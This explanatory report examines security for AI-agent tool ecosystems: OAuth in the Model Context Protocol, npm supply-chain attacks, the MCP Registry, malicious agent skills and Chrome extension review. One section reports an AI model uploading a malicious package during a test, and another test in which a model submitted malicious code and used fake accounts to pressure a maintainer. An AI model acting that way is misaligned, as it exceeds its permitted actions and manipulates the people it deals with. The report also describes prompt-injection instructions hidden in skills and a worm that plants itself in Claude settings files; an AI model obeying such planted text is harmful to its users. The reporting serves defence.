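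Researchers also keep finding new attacks. The working group adopted *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025) less than a year after finishing RFC 9700.

### Tests for a narrower version

OpenID Connect shows a quicker way to deal with too many options. OAuth grants access but doesn't identify the user to a website, though many developers used it for that. The OpenID Foundation, an industry body, built OpenID Connect on top of OAuth to handle login and left far fewer details optional. In 2013, Bray saw it as an attempt at a real protocol, where a client and a server from different makers should work together immediately.

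The foundation began certifying products in 2015. A developer chooses a profile and runs the foundation's test software against the product. The software acts as the other party in the exchange and includes deliberate errors. For instance, it sends a login server a request to direct a user to an unregistered return address, which the server has to refuse. The developer submits the results with a signed statement that the product conforms, and the foundation publishes them.

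This is self-certification, so nobody from the foundation inspects the code or checks that later updates still pass. But it does catch the kind of mistake that a written warning relies on the reader to avoid. The foundation also certifies products for FAPI, a stricter profile for banks and others with valuable data, and Brazil's open-finance scheme required participants to have that certification. The scheme thus combined a narrow profile, a test and a penalty for failing, a combination ordinary OAuth never had.

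### MCP chooses its parts

MCP's first release, in November 2024, required no authentication for remote servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to MCP's origin as a way to connect programs on one machine.

In March 2025 MCP's maintainers added OAuth to the protocol. Authorisation remained optional, but a remote server that used the new scheme had to follow OAuth 2.1, which was and still is a draft. Clients had to use the authorisation code flow with PKCE. MCP therefore skipped the years in which OAuth developers could choose the implicit or password flow.

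The June 2025 version dealt with tokens that end up at the wrong server. A malicious MCP server that received Ana's calendar token could have passed it to the real calendar server and read her appointments. The new version required clients to name the server they wanted a token for, and servers to check that a token was meant for them. It also required each server to publish a file that tells clients which authorisation server to use.

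In November 2025 the maintainers changed the preferred method of registration, and in July 2026 they tightened several checks. One of these checks addresses the "mix-up" attack, which academic researchers found in a mathematical analysis of OAuth in 2016. A client that uses several authorisation servers can confuse a malicious server with an honest one and send the malicious server a code that the honest one issued. An MCP host may connect to dozens of servers, so it is more exposed than a website with two login buttons.

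The defence is for the authorisation server to put its name in the response. According to the Model Context Protocol release notes (2026), clients MUST check the name if it is there, but authorisation servers are only told that they SHOULD include it. If an honest server leaves it out, the client has nothing to check. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that clients must keep credentials from different authorisation servers separate.

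Nearly all of these protections came from IETF documents. The IETF published PKCE in 2015 and its defence against mix-up attacks in 2022. MCP's maintainers completed all four revisions in only sixteen months because they could choose from a decade of finished work. For registration, they had much less existing work to use.

### How a server gets to know a client

OAuth's designers assumed that clients and servers would know each other in advance. A developer who wanted access to Google's calendars registered once by filling in a form at Google. With MCP, any of hundreds of hosts might connect to any of thousands of servers, which is too many combinations to register by hand.

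Dynamic Client Registration (DCR), an IETF standard from 2015, automates the registration form. The client sends its name and return address to the server, which stores them and replies with a client ID. MCP's maintainers recommended DCR in March 2025. DCR requires a server to take registrations from strangers and judge whether each one is safe. Bucknall and colleagues explain that DCR put too much of the burden on server developers, who often lacked the expertise to implement it correctly.

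With Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD), a client doesn't have to register separately. Its ID is a web address, where its maker publishes a small file with the client's name and permitted return addresses. According to Alpic's *The July 2026 MCP release changes how AI assistants sign users*, the authorisation server fetches this file at login, confirms that it contains the same web address, checks the return address against the permitted ones and shows the client's name on the consent page. The server doesn't have to store anything.

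This is an improvement because an attacker can no longer claim a well-known client's ID and add his own website as a return address unless he controls that client's domain. But clients still choose the name in their own file. An attacker could publish a file on his own domain and call his program "Claude", so the consent page should show the domain as well. Programs on a user's computer are also vulnerable because their return address points to the computer itself, where another program may be able to receive the code.

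CIMD is also only a draft at the IETF, and many authorisation servers don't support it yet. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* gives this as the reason for keeping DCR available. Model Context Protocol (2026) includes DCR in its July list of deprecated features, which starts the notice period that MCP now requires before removal. The maintainers have to keep repairing DCR until then, and in the same release they added a requirement for clients that still use it, to avoid conflicts over return addresses.

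### What researchers found on live servers

Zhou and colleagues tested how well remote servers had implemented all this. They used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices, to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. A script then sent each one an MCP greeting, and 7,973 gave a valid reply.

Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without authentication. Most of those the researchers looked at were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One was a company's customer database that its owner had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or office addresses.

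Another 2,428 servers used OAuth, and 1,118 of those advertised DCR. After removing duplicates and servers they could not test, the researchers had 119 left. They connected to these with the coding assistant Copilot and recorded the traffic. Their software reconstructed each login, looked for missing protections, and then sent altered requests, such as a registration with a hostile return address. It raised 379 alerts, of which the researchers confirmed 325 by hand.

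All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and 96.6% had a flaw in client registration. The typical attack resembles the one from 2009. The attacker registers a client with his own return address and sends the victim a login link. When the victim approves the request on the genuine login page, the server sends the code to the attacker. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the login and has the secret. In another version of the flaw, a server accepts a client ID that nobody has registered, so the attacker can pose as a familiar program.

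The 96.6% figure covers only servers that offered DCR, because the researchers could not automate the tests on others, so it doesn't describe OAuth on MCP servers in general. The 119 servers were about one in twenty of those with OAuth. The sample also leaves out 316 servers that companies had protected with strict access controls, and those may well be safer. To avoid harming real users, the researchers did not carry any attack as far as stealing data.

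The figure also reflects the design of DCR as much as the carelessness of developers. A server that registers any client has little basis for refusing an address it has never seen. It can show the address clearly on the consent page, and it can require addresses on the user's own machine or on a list of known hosts, but either restriction excludes some legitimate clients. Replacing DCR was therefore a better response than publishing more advice on using it safely.

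Other results do point to mistakes by developers. Flaws in the category that covers weak PKCE checks and uninformative consent pages affected 85.7% of the servers. MCP had required PKCE for more than a year when the study appeared, but not every server enforced it. The researchers' software could help, because it already automates most of the checks that a conformance test for MCP logins would need. A person would still have to review the consent pages and weed out false alarms.

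Open registration also gives up the ability to block a malicious client for everyone at once. In spring 2017, a malicious program posing as a Google product asked Gmail users for access to their email and contacts, and reached about a million of them. Google stopped it in roughly an hour, and could do so for every user because it controlled access to all their accounts. If an attacker registers a fake client with a thousand MCP servers, each server's operator has to notice and remove it.

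### Which agent, and acting for whom?

So far Ana's chatbot has dealt directly with the calendar company, but often an MCP server sits between them. Of the 119 servers, 81 connected to an outside service on the user's behalf. With one of these, Ana would log in twice: once to let the chatbot use the MCP server, and once to let that server use her calendar. Zhou and colleagues found that some servers used PKCE for the first login but not the second. Others included the chatbot's return address in the second login without protecting it, so an attacker could change the address and receive the code.

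With OAuth, the calendar company knows which client has access and for which user, but not which of the chatbot's agents made a request or whether that agent was working for another one. Using token exchange, an OAuth extension from 2020, a program can swap its token for a new one that names both the user and the program now acting. The new token can also list earlier programs in the chain, though servers may use that list only for information, not to decide on access. The list would help an investigator trace a request to A2A's customs agent back to the shop, but the customs agent couldn't use it to refuse a request that had come through an agent it didn't trust.

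IETF participants are now discussing how much to add. At their side meeting in March 2026, they agreed that agents need their own identities and that OAuth and the work of WIMSE, the IETF's workload identity group, should be reused as far as possible, according to the *Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting*. They disagreed about what an agent is. Some wanted to treat it as a workload, which is running software whose platform vouches for it. Others were unsure or thought the answer depended on the use.

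If a company gives an agent an account like an employee's, the agent may keep its access after the person who set it up leaves, whereas the access of an agent that runs as a workload acting for a named user can end with that user's. Participants also mentioned three drafts for recording chains of agents, and argued over which IETF group should handle them.

MCP's maintainers have already adopted a solution for companies. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) lists enterprise-managed authorisation as an extension to the protocol, and *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) dates its release to 18 June. The company's own login service decides which MCP servers its employees' agents may use, so employees don't have to judge a consent page for each one. This removes the easiest target for the registration attack, at least on servers that accept no other login. The extension does little for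 someone like Ana, who has no IT department.

### When an option becomes a weakness

A safe method gives little protection while an unsafe one remains available, because attackers can choose the unsafe one. A server that accepts CIMD but still lets unknown clients register through DCR is as open to the registration attack as before. Making CIMD the preferred method in November 2025 helped only where operators also switched off DCR, and they can't do that until their users' hosts support CIMD. The makers of the main hosts could speed this up more than anyone else. If Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all used CIMD, most operators could switch off DCR without losing many users, well before the specification requires it.

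The case against generic frameworks is less clear. A strict OAuth in 2012 might have been safer, but companies with other needs might have ignored it and built their own systems. The stronger criticism is that the IETF published a framework without a narrow version for ordinary developers, and still hasn't finished one. Meanwhile, thousands of people with no security training had to choose between options that experts disagreed about.

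MCP's maintainers avoided most of that by fixing their choices at the start, and they replaced their worst choice within eight months. A2A's maintainers have left more choices open. An Agent Card lists whichever login methods its agent accepts, so two agents that both follow the specification may share no method, or only a weak one. If every agent that needs a login had to support one narrow OAuth profile, with a public test for it, any two of them would share a sound method.

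## What does npm show about leaving security to a registry?

OAuth can limit what a program does with Ana's calendar, but it can't show whether the program is malicious. To judge that, users depend partly on the registry it came from. Many MCP servers come from npm, the world's largest package registry. npm, Inc. ran the registry until 2020, when Microsoft's GitHub bought the company.

### How a stranger's code reaches a user's machine

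Anyone with an account can publish a package on npm under a name nobody has taken. Developers publish more than 30,000 packages there each day, according to GitHub.

Most packages rely on other packages, called dependencies, which have dependencies of their own. A developer who installs one package receives the whole tree. Each package also specifies which versions of its dependencies it accepts, often as a range. For example, "^1.0.0" accepts 1.0.0 and any later version before 2.0.0. Both bug fixes and malicious code can therefore reach thousands of projects without anyone asking for them. Developers can record exact versions in a lock file, which protects them until somebody updates the file.

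A package can also contain install scripts, which are commands that npm runs during installation, for example to build a component for the user's computer. Until July 2026, npm ran these scripts automatically for every package in the tree. A malicious package could therefore run commands before anyone had used it, even if the developer had never heard of it.

### left-pad: an author deletes his code

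In March 2016 the messaging company Kik asked npm for the package name "kik", which the programmer Azer Koçulu was already using. npm's dispute policy was to give users the package they would expect, so its staff awarded the name to Kik. Koçulu then deleted his kik package and 272 others, as npm explained that week.

One of them, left-pad, was a tiny tool that added characters to the start of a piece of text. Large programs depended on it indirectly, and soon hundreds of installations a minute were failing. Another developer published an identical package within ten minutes but numbered it 1.0.0. Some projects needed exactly version 0.0.3, so npm's staff restored that version from a backup. The disruption lasted two and a half hours.

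Under the rule that followed, authors could freely delete a version only in its first 24 hours. After that they had to ask npm, whose staff would refuse if the removal broke other packages. Within days, some users published packages that depended on everything in the registry, which would have given every package a dependent and made all of them hard to delete. npm's *on dependency squatter packages* (2016) announced the removal of these packages. The window for free deletion is now generally 72 hours, according to BTW Media.

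### event-stream: a new maintainer turns out to be a thief

In 2018 an attacker persuaded event-stream's author to hand over control of the popular package. On 9 September the attacker added a dependency named flatmap-stream, which contained encrypted code. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that the decryption key was the description of the Bitcoin wallet Copay, so the code did nothing in any other project.

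In the Copay wallet, the malicious code searched for accounts with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys to the attacker. It got into several released versions of the wallet. npm's security team heard about the code on 26 November, eleven weeks after the harmful release. By then event-stream had 1.5 million downloads a week, and CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* roughly estimates that 12 million downloads had included the malicious code.

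npm removed the harmful versions and took over event-stream itself. Security Boulevard's *How npm Security Collapsed Thanks To a 2FA Exploit* (2025) lists this attack among the incidents that led GitHub to require two-factor login from maintainers of popular packages. But the thief had legitimate access and would have passed any login check. Telling users that the package had changed hands would have addressed the problem more directly.

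### September 2025: a fake login page and a worm

Two-factor login (2FA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, often a one-time code. On 8 September 2025 Josh Junon, who helped maintain several very popular packages, received an email telling him to update his 2FA settings. A link in it led to a copy of npm's login page on a domain the attackers had apparently registered two days earlier. Junon entered his password and code, and the attackers used them on the real site.

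The attackers added malicious code to at least 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week, according to Krebs on Security (2025). The code redirected cryptocurrency payments made in a browser. The security company Aikido spotted it and alerted Junon, and the clean-up took hours. A one-time code works for whoever enters it first, but a physical security key won't respond to a fake site. Nicholas Weaver of the International Computer Science Institute thought npm was negligent not to require such keys, or something similar, from all contributors.

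Shai-Hulud appeared six days later. It was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. When a developer installed an infected package, an install script searched the machine for an npm token, a string that lets automated tools publish without a person logging in. The worm then copied itself into the 20 most popular packages it could change with that token and published new versions of them. It also posted stolen credentials publicly on GitHub.

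Krebs on Security reported 187 infected packages after two days, including some from the security company CrowdStrike. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, put the total above 500 in its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). Weaver wanted npm to require a person to explicitly approve every release.

GitHub removed the infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. In *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), it promised to limit developers to three ways of publishing: from their own computer with 2FA, with a token that lasts seven days, or through a method called trusted publishing. It also planned to replace one-time codes with phishing-resistant 2FA. A second wave of the worm arrived before these changes were complete. According to GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025), the worm's makers had altered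 it to get around earlier defences and added destructive functions.

### How trusted publishing works

Trusted publishing removes the stored token that Shai-Hulud was looking for. Suppose a team keeps the code of an email package on GitHub.

1. On npm, the team records which repository and which workflow may publish the package. A workflow is a series of automated steps, such as testing the code and building a release.
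2. When the team releases a version, GitHub runs the workflow and gives it a signed, short-lived identity token.
3. npm checks that the token comes from the recorded repository and workflow, then accepts the package.
4. The package carries a provenance record, a signed statement of the repository, the exact state of the code and the workflow that produced it.

If a package normally published this way is published another way, outsiders have a reason to investigate. After the attack on Junon, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido argued that publishers of popular packages should have to show where the packages came from. Such a rule would have stopped that attack, because the thieves had Junon's npm account but not his GitHub account.

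GitHub had hoped that developers would gradually adopt trusted publishing on their own. Bucknall and colleagues explain that voluntary adoption of security measures often fails because each adopter takes on the burden, while much of the benefit depends on everyone else adopting them too. On npm, a careful maintainer can still receive a worm through a careless maintainer's package.

### When a malicious package has a valid record

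In July 2026 an attacker published malware through the trusted publishing system of AsyncAPI, a widely used set of developer tools. The attacker proposed a change to one of the project's repositories, and a badly configured workflow ran the attacker's code with access to the project's secrets. Soon afterwards the attacker was making changes as the project's bot, although Microsoft (2026) could not establish exactly how the bot's credentials leaked.

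The project's own release workflow then built and published five malicious versions in about ninety minutes. All five had valid provenance records that correctly identified the repository, the code and the workflow, but nobody with authority had approved the code. Someone had demonstrated the weakness in April, and a proposed fix from May was still under review.

Three weeks later, attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a storage library. They added malicious files to the project and immediately released a new version, again with valid provenance (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*). The resulting worm reached more than 430 packages.

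The worm, ChainDrop, also used stolen npm tokens and checked whether each one could bypass 2FA. Microsoft found that the worm could add files to the Claude and VS Code settings in projects it reached. Using either program on one of those projects could restart the worm, even after the developer had removed the infected package. A package registry can't remove those copies because they are in the project's own files.

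| Measure | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2FA with one-time codes | Use of a stolen password alone | Fake login pages, stolen tokens, dishonest maintainers |
| 2FA with security keys | Fake login pages as well | Stolen tokens, dishonest maintainers |
| Short-lived tokens | Thieves who save tokens for a later attack | A worm that uses a token within minutes |
| Trusted publishing | Theft of a stored publishing token | Someone who controls the repository or its workflow |
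| Provenance records | False claims about where a package was built | Malicious code added to the real repository |

### What npm changed in 2026

GitHub added several more defences in 2026. One, in force since June, stops the most important npm accounts from making changes for 72 hours after someone changes their email address or uses a 2FA recovery code. The attackers changed Junon's email address, so the freeze might have limited the damage, but future attackers can avoid changing the address.

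Staged publishing, available since May, holds a release until a maintainer approves it with 2FA. It comes closest to what Weaver asked for, and could have stopped the AsyncAPI releases if the approver had noticed something wrong. But it is optional, and a dishonest maintainer can approve their own malware.

npm version 12 came out in July and no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the developer allows them, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) had announced. ChainDrop still relied mainly on install scripts a month later, presumably because many developers hadn't upgraded. AsyncAPI's attackers avoided the restriction altogether by placing their code where it ran as soon as another program loaded the package.

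The rival installer pnpm, which fetches packages from the same registry, had blocked these scripts by default since January 2025, according to Stéphane Robert's blog. Since April 2026 pnpm has also refused versions less than 24 hours old. npm offers a similar waiting period, but developers have to switch it on. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates, now waits three days by default, except for security fixes.

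Waiting to install a new release can protect developers without anyone else being infected first, because companies such as Aikido scan new releases automatically and can find malware that nobody has installed. But waiting did not help event-stream's users, because the malware stayed hidden for eleven weeks, and a fixed delay has to be short or developers will turn it off.

Approval prompts have a similar weakness. OpenSourceMalware expects developers to approve install scripts out of habit once blocked scripts have broken a few of their builds. That criticism is fair if the prompt appears constantly, but npm lets a team save its list of approved scripts, so developers shouldn't have to approve the same ones at every installation.

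The slowest change concerns tokens that bypass 2FA. GitHub announced its stricter publishing rules in September 2025, but these tokens can still publish directly until around January 2027, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). ChainDrop's makers exploited these tokens in the meantime.

Malware also keeps getting past npm's scanner. In September 2026, Aikido found a known version of the Shai-Hulud worm in four new releases (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*). A month later, *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) described eight malicious packages from a campaign that began in August 2023.

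Part of the difficulty is the number of releases. GitHub scans every version and finds malicious code in hundreds of new packages a day, but a person confirms each finding before GitHub acts. If the scanner wrongly blocked even 1% of 30,000 packages a day, it would stop 300 honest developers from publishing. npm therefore has to accept some missed malware or some delay for everybody. It could reasonably accept more delay for packages with millions of users, where a mistake does the most harm.

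### The MCP Registry: a catalogue without the code

The official MCP Registry stores descriptions of servers, including where to find each server's package, while the code itself stays on npm or elsewhere. An MCP working group runs the registry and handles its publishing rules and moderation, according to Model Context Protocol's charter for the group. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry* (2025) lists the main maintainers as employees of Anthropic, GitHub and PulseMCP, a company with its own catalogue of servers.

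Publishers must prove they control the name they use. To use a name based on a GitHub account, they must log in to that account. To use a name based on a web domain, they must add a record to the domain's settings or put a file on its website. An impostor therefore can't list a server under Postmark's domain without controlling that domain.

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* describes the registry as "quite permissive". The registry's operators remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work at all. They leave code scanning to others, and Model Context Protocol suggests that marketplaces built on the registry's data could add security checks or ratings, or choose which servers to list. In July 2026 the registry was still in preview, with a warning that its operators might make breaking changes or erase its data.

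Companies can also run private sub-registries that draw on the official list, as Model Context Protocol (2025) proposed when the registry launched. A bank could include only the exact server versions its staff had examined. This is probably the safest way to use the registry, but it requires staff who can examine servers. Someone at home who adds an email server to a chatbot has to hope that npm or a marketplace has examined it.

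### Would these rules have caught postmark-mcp?

The false Postmark server tests nearly all of these rules, because its publisher used his own account rather than a stolen one. Stronger login, shorter-lived tokens and trusted publishing would have made no difference, and his provenance record could have been accurate.

A rule on names had the best chance of stopping the impostor. Postmark had not published its own MCP server on npm, so anyone could take the name "postmark-mcp". Under the policy that gave "kik" to Kik, npm might well have transferred the name to Postmark, but only after Postmark complained. The MCP Registry checks names before it lists a server. Its rule would have stopped the impostor from using a name based on Postmark's domain, but he could have listed "postmark-mcp" under his own GitHub name. A user would have noticed only if the host showed the full name clearly.

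Scanning would have been less reliable. A check when the server was first listed would have found nothing, because the first 15 versions were clean. A scanner that looks for password theft or disguised code might also have missed the harmful line, because email programs have good reasons to offer blind copies. A person comparing the package with Postmark's own version would have been more likely to find the added address.

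The package was downloaded more than 1,643 times before its removal, according to ThaiCERT. Downloads include automated copies, so the number of victims is unknown. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer deleted the package from npm himself. The deletion prevented new installations, but copies already installed could keep forwarding emails.

npm's newest restriction would not have helped either, because the harmful line ran when the server sent an email, not during installation. The same applies to many MCP servers. Hosts often start them with npx, an npm command that can fetch and run a package in one step, so malicious code gets its chance even if install scripts are off.

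Install scripts still matter in some cases. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479*, an entry in a public database of malicious packages, describes a 2026 package named mcp-server-github. The package imitated the official "@modelcontextprotocol/server-github", and its install script sent details of the user's computer to an outside address. Only the owner of a prefix such as "@modelcontextprotocol" can publish under it, but anyone can register an unused name that has no prefix.

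### Malware written in ordinary language

Agent skills are harder still to scan. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with programs, that an agent reads to do a particular job. In February 2026 the security company Koi examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Most included instructions for users to install a supposedly necessary program that stole passwords and other data. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub.

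The security company Snyk found a lower rate that month. It scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace and confirmed by hand that 76 of them, about 2%, were malicious. The two companies used different samples and methods, and both sell security products, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for skills in general. Even 2% would be a lot for a marketplace whose users give these instructions to an agent with access to their files.

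ClawHub then began checking uploads with the malware scanner VirusTotal, but OpenClaw's developers conceded that a well-hidden prompt injection might still get through. A scanner can recognise a known malicious program, but an instruction such as "send a copy of each report to this address" may be an attack in one skill and the intended function of another.

### When the uploader is an AI model

Registries have so far assumed that a person is behind each attack. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a security test. The model had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

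In a separate test in July, the same model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), which ran the test, reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no harm resulted. The testers had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, so the test doesn't show how often a released model would do this.

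The method resembles the event-stream attack, in which a person had to win an author's trust. An AI model could try the same with many maintainers at once, at little cost. Security keys don't help an overworked volunteer judge whether several friendly contributors are real. A second reviewer from outside the project would help more, at least for packages with many users.

### The registry as rule-maker

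Registry operators know how attackers distribute malware, and GitHub has used that knowledge to write better rules for npm. But developers who publish on npm can comment on those rules but not vote on them. Moving decisions from MCP's maintainers to the registries would also leave the same companies in control. Microsoft owns GitHub and holds a platinum seat at the AAIF, and employees of Anthropic and GitHub have helped run the MCP Registry.

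npm is in a better position to check servers than anyone who only writes a specification, because it holds the code of every version. The MCP Registry gave up that advantage by storing only descriptions. It relies on npm to find malware, while npm has no particular reason to compare an email server's behaviour with its description in the MCP Registry. Somebody has to make that comparison, and the marketplaces and hosts that present servers to users are the likeliest candidates.

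Registries can also punish violators more quickly than the other bodies considered so far. After Shai-Hulud, GitHub removed more than 500 packages from npm so that no one else could install them from there. But a banned publisher can open a new account, and copies already installed keep running unless the host's maker blocks them.

Developers who disagree with GitHub have no outside body to appeal to. They can switch to pnpm and get stricter defaults without leaving the registry, and pnpm's example may have encouraged GitHub to follow. Switching gives people who install packages some influence, but it doesn't help an author who believes npm wrongly removed their work.

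GitHub can remove a package within hours, but it has taken much longer to change the rules for all developers. Thousands of projects depended on install scripts and tokens that bypass 2FA, so GitHub had to give them time to adapt. The MCP Registry's operators still have more freedom, because they have warned users to expect incompatible changes while it is in preview. They could use the preview to require a provenance record for every package, and a new entry for every new version, before developers come to depend on looser rules.

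## What do browser extensions and app stores show about review by the platform owner?

A registry can't stop a malicious server that people have already installed, but the maker of a host can, and it can also decide which servers its users see. Google has had the same power over browser extensions since it opened the Chrome Web Store in 2011, and researchers have measured how well Google's control has worked.

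### How a store controls an extension

A browser extension is a small program, usually by an outside developer, that adds a function to the browser. Like an MCP server, it often works inside the user's accounts. For example, an extension that checks the grammar of emails has to read them. It reaches the user in five steps:

1. The developer lists the extension's permissions in a file called the manifest, which names the browser functions it needs and the websites it runs on.
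2. The developer uploads the extension to the store. According to Google's *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (2024), machine-learning systems examine it first, and then a member of staff looks at its images, description and policies. The results can lead to a closer examination of the code.
3. Chrome shows the user a summary of the permissions, and the user decides whether to install the extension.
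4. When the developer publishes a new version, it goes through the store's review and Chrome installs it automatically. Chrome asks the user again only if the new version needs permissions that call for a new warning.
5. Google keeps checking the extensions it lists. If it finds a severe risk, it removes the extension from the store and disables it in every browser that has it.

As on npm, automatic updates spread malicious changes as quickly as security fixes.

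### How long harmful extensions stayed listed

In *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) studied extensions that Google had removed as harmful. They used data from ChromeStats, a service that copies the store's contents daily. Between July 2020 and May 2023, Google removed 10,426 extensions for malware and 15,404 for breaking its policies. They also included 184 extensions in which an earlier study had found security flaws. The store also listed 226,762 extensions with no known problem.

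The malicious extensions had been in the store for 380 days on average, counting from last update to removal. One of them, TeleApp, lasted eight and a half years. The extensions with flaws had been there for 1,248 days on average, and half were still available and unfixed two years after the earlier study.

Users couldn't identify the malware themselves. The malicious extensions that had ratings had a median score of 4.997 out of 5, compared with 5 for the harmless ones. Popularity didn't indicate safety either, since a quarter of the malicious extensions had more than 5,000 users, while three-quarters of the harmless ones had 220 or fewer.

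*Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) covers 366,617 extensions collected from the Chrome Web Store over the four years to March 2024. It estimates that malware stayed in the store for a median of 282 days. Of the extensions Google removed for any violation, only 13% were removed within a month.

The researchers also wrote software that compares how extensions behave. It flagged 17,021 extensions still in the store that closely resembled ones Google had removed. The researchers classed 86% of the flagged extensions as republished versions of removed ones, and 11% came from publishers with known violations. Hsu and colleagues similarly found nine screenshot extensions that shared the same background code, three of which Google removed on separate dates in January, February and March 2023.

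Most of the offending extensions were probably more a nuisance than a danger. Among the largest groups Moreno and colleagues examined, 83% of the extensions put a new background picture in each empty browser tab. Google banned large numbers of near-identical extensions of this kind in 2021. It labelled hundreds of them as malware and removed others for lesser violations, although the researchers found no meaningful difference in behaviour between the two sets.

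Both studies rely on Google's record of removals, so they can't include malware that Google never noticed or that its reviewers rejected before listing. They therefore don't show what share of bad extensions the review stops. Google says it stops the overwhelming majority, and that less than 1% of installs in 2024 included malware. That is compatible with the researchers' results, because Chrome's extensions had 1.6 billion users in 2023, counting a person once for each extension, and even 0.5% of that would be eight million.

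The studies show that Google was slow to learn from its own decisions. The staff of an MCP server directory could avoid this with little effort by comparing each new entry with every entry they have already removed.

A store may also keep offering malware long after another store has removed it. In *Two Heads are Better Than One*, Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026) matched extensions in Google's Chrome store with their counterparts in Microsoft's store for its Edge browser. They found 11 malicious extensions, with almost 134,000 users, that stayed in Microsoft's store for an average of 551 days after Google had removed the Chrome versions for malware. In December 2025 the researchers told Microsoft about seven that were still available, and it removed five of them within a day. The makers of agent directories could notify each other automatically whenever they remove a server for malware.

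### When a trusted extension changes

Cyberhaven sells software that stops employees from leaking company data, partly through a Chrome extension. On 24 December 2024 an attacker used phishing to gain access to the company's Chrome Web Store account. The attacker published a malicious version of the extension, which passed Google's usual review. Chrome installed it automatically for about a day. Cyberhaven detected it just before midnight on 25 December and removed it within an hour.

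The phishing email led to a genuine Google consent page, where the employee approved a malicious program's request to manage the company's extensions, so the attacker didn't need the employee's password. The same weakness in OAuth let a fake Google product into a million Gmail accounts in 2017. ADGM (2025), a financial centre in Abu Dhabi that issues warnings about cyber threats, reported that at least 35 other extensions, with about 2.6 million users in total, contained the same code.

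Attackers can also buy extensions. Make Tech Easier describes how developers sell them on auction sites such as Flippa and then fill in a Google form to transfer the listing. The new owner gets the existing users and the permissions they granted. Users get no notice apart from a change in the developer's details.

QuickLens, an extension for searching the screen with Google Lens, had about 7,000 users and a "featured" badge from Google. According to TechRepublic's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Deliver Malware, Steal Crypto Wallets*, its ownership changed in early February 2026, and a malicious update followed on 17 February. The update stole data from cryptocurrency wallets. It also removed every page's security headers, the instructions websites send to browsers to block certain attacks. ShotBird, a screenshot extension originally from the same developer, turned malicious too and was still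 in the store when The Hacker News (2026) reported on it.

Google could have treated the transfer of QuickLens as a new submission by withdrawing the badge, examining the new owner's first update by hand, and asking users whether they still wanted the extension. Agent directories will face the same problem and may find it harder to notice. If a company sells its MCP server together with the web domain, the address stays the same and the directory's operator may never learn of the sale.

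### Manifest V3

Google released Manifest V3, a new set of technical rules for extensions, in November 2020. One new rule requires an extension to include all its code in the package. Under the old rules, an extension could download more code later, which reviewers never saw.

The other main change affected how extensions block ads and trackers. An ad blocker used to inspect each request before the browser sent it and decide whether to let it through. Under Manifest V3 the extension gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. Google argued that this was faster and more private, because a blocker no longer had to see everything the user did online.

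Critics pointed out that Google earns most of its money from advertising. The new method limited the number of rules and stopped blockers from using their own logic to decide on each request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, added that the security benefit was small, because extensions could still watch the user's traffic even if they couldn't block it. Mozilla kept the old method available in Firefox. Google raised the limits on rules after these complaints but went ahead with the change, and by mid-2025 it had switched off the old kind of extension for ordinary users.

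The ban on downloaded code is easy to defend, since a review offers little protection if the program can replace its own code afterwards. But the ban didn't keep malware out. Moreno and colleagues found that about 40% of the extensions Google had labelled as malware used Manifest V3. According to Hsu and colleagues' figures, that is close to Manifest V3's share of all extensions in the store in mid-2023. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods, but the new rules don't seem to have hindered attackers much. The QuickLens extension turned malicious in 2026, when every extension in Chrome had to follow those rules.

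The evidence for the new blocking method is weaker. The critics' worst fears haven't come true either. Researchers at Goethe University Frankfurt found in 2025 that the new ad blockers worked about as well as the old ones. But Google alone made the decision about software that reduces its own income, and developers who doubted its motives had nobody independent to ask. A host's maker will be in the same position whenever it restricts servers that compete with its own products.

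### Three directories for agents

OpenAI lists reviewed servers as part of what it now calls plugins, in a directory shared by ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. According to *Upload and submit your plugin*, OpenAI first checks the identity of the person or company. Developers prove that they control the server's domain by posting a code there, and OpenAI scans the server's tools. Developers also supply a test account, a video, five requests that the plugin should handle and three that it should not. An email plugin might have to find a message in one test and refuse to open somebody else's mailbox in another. Under OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the company can reject a plugin if a tool marked as read-only changes something.

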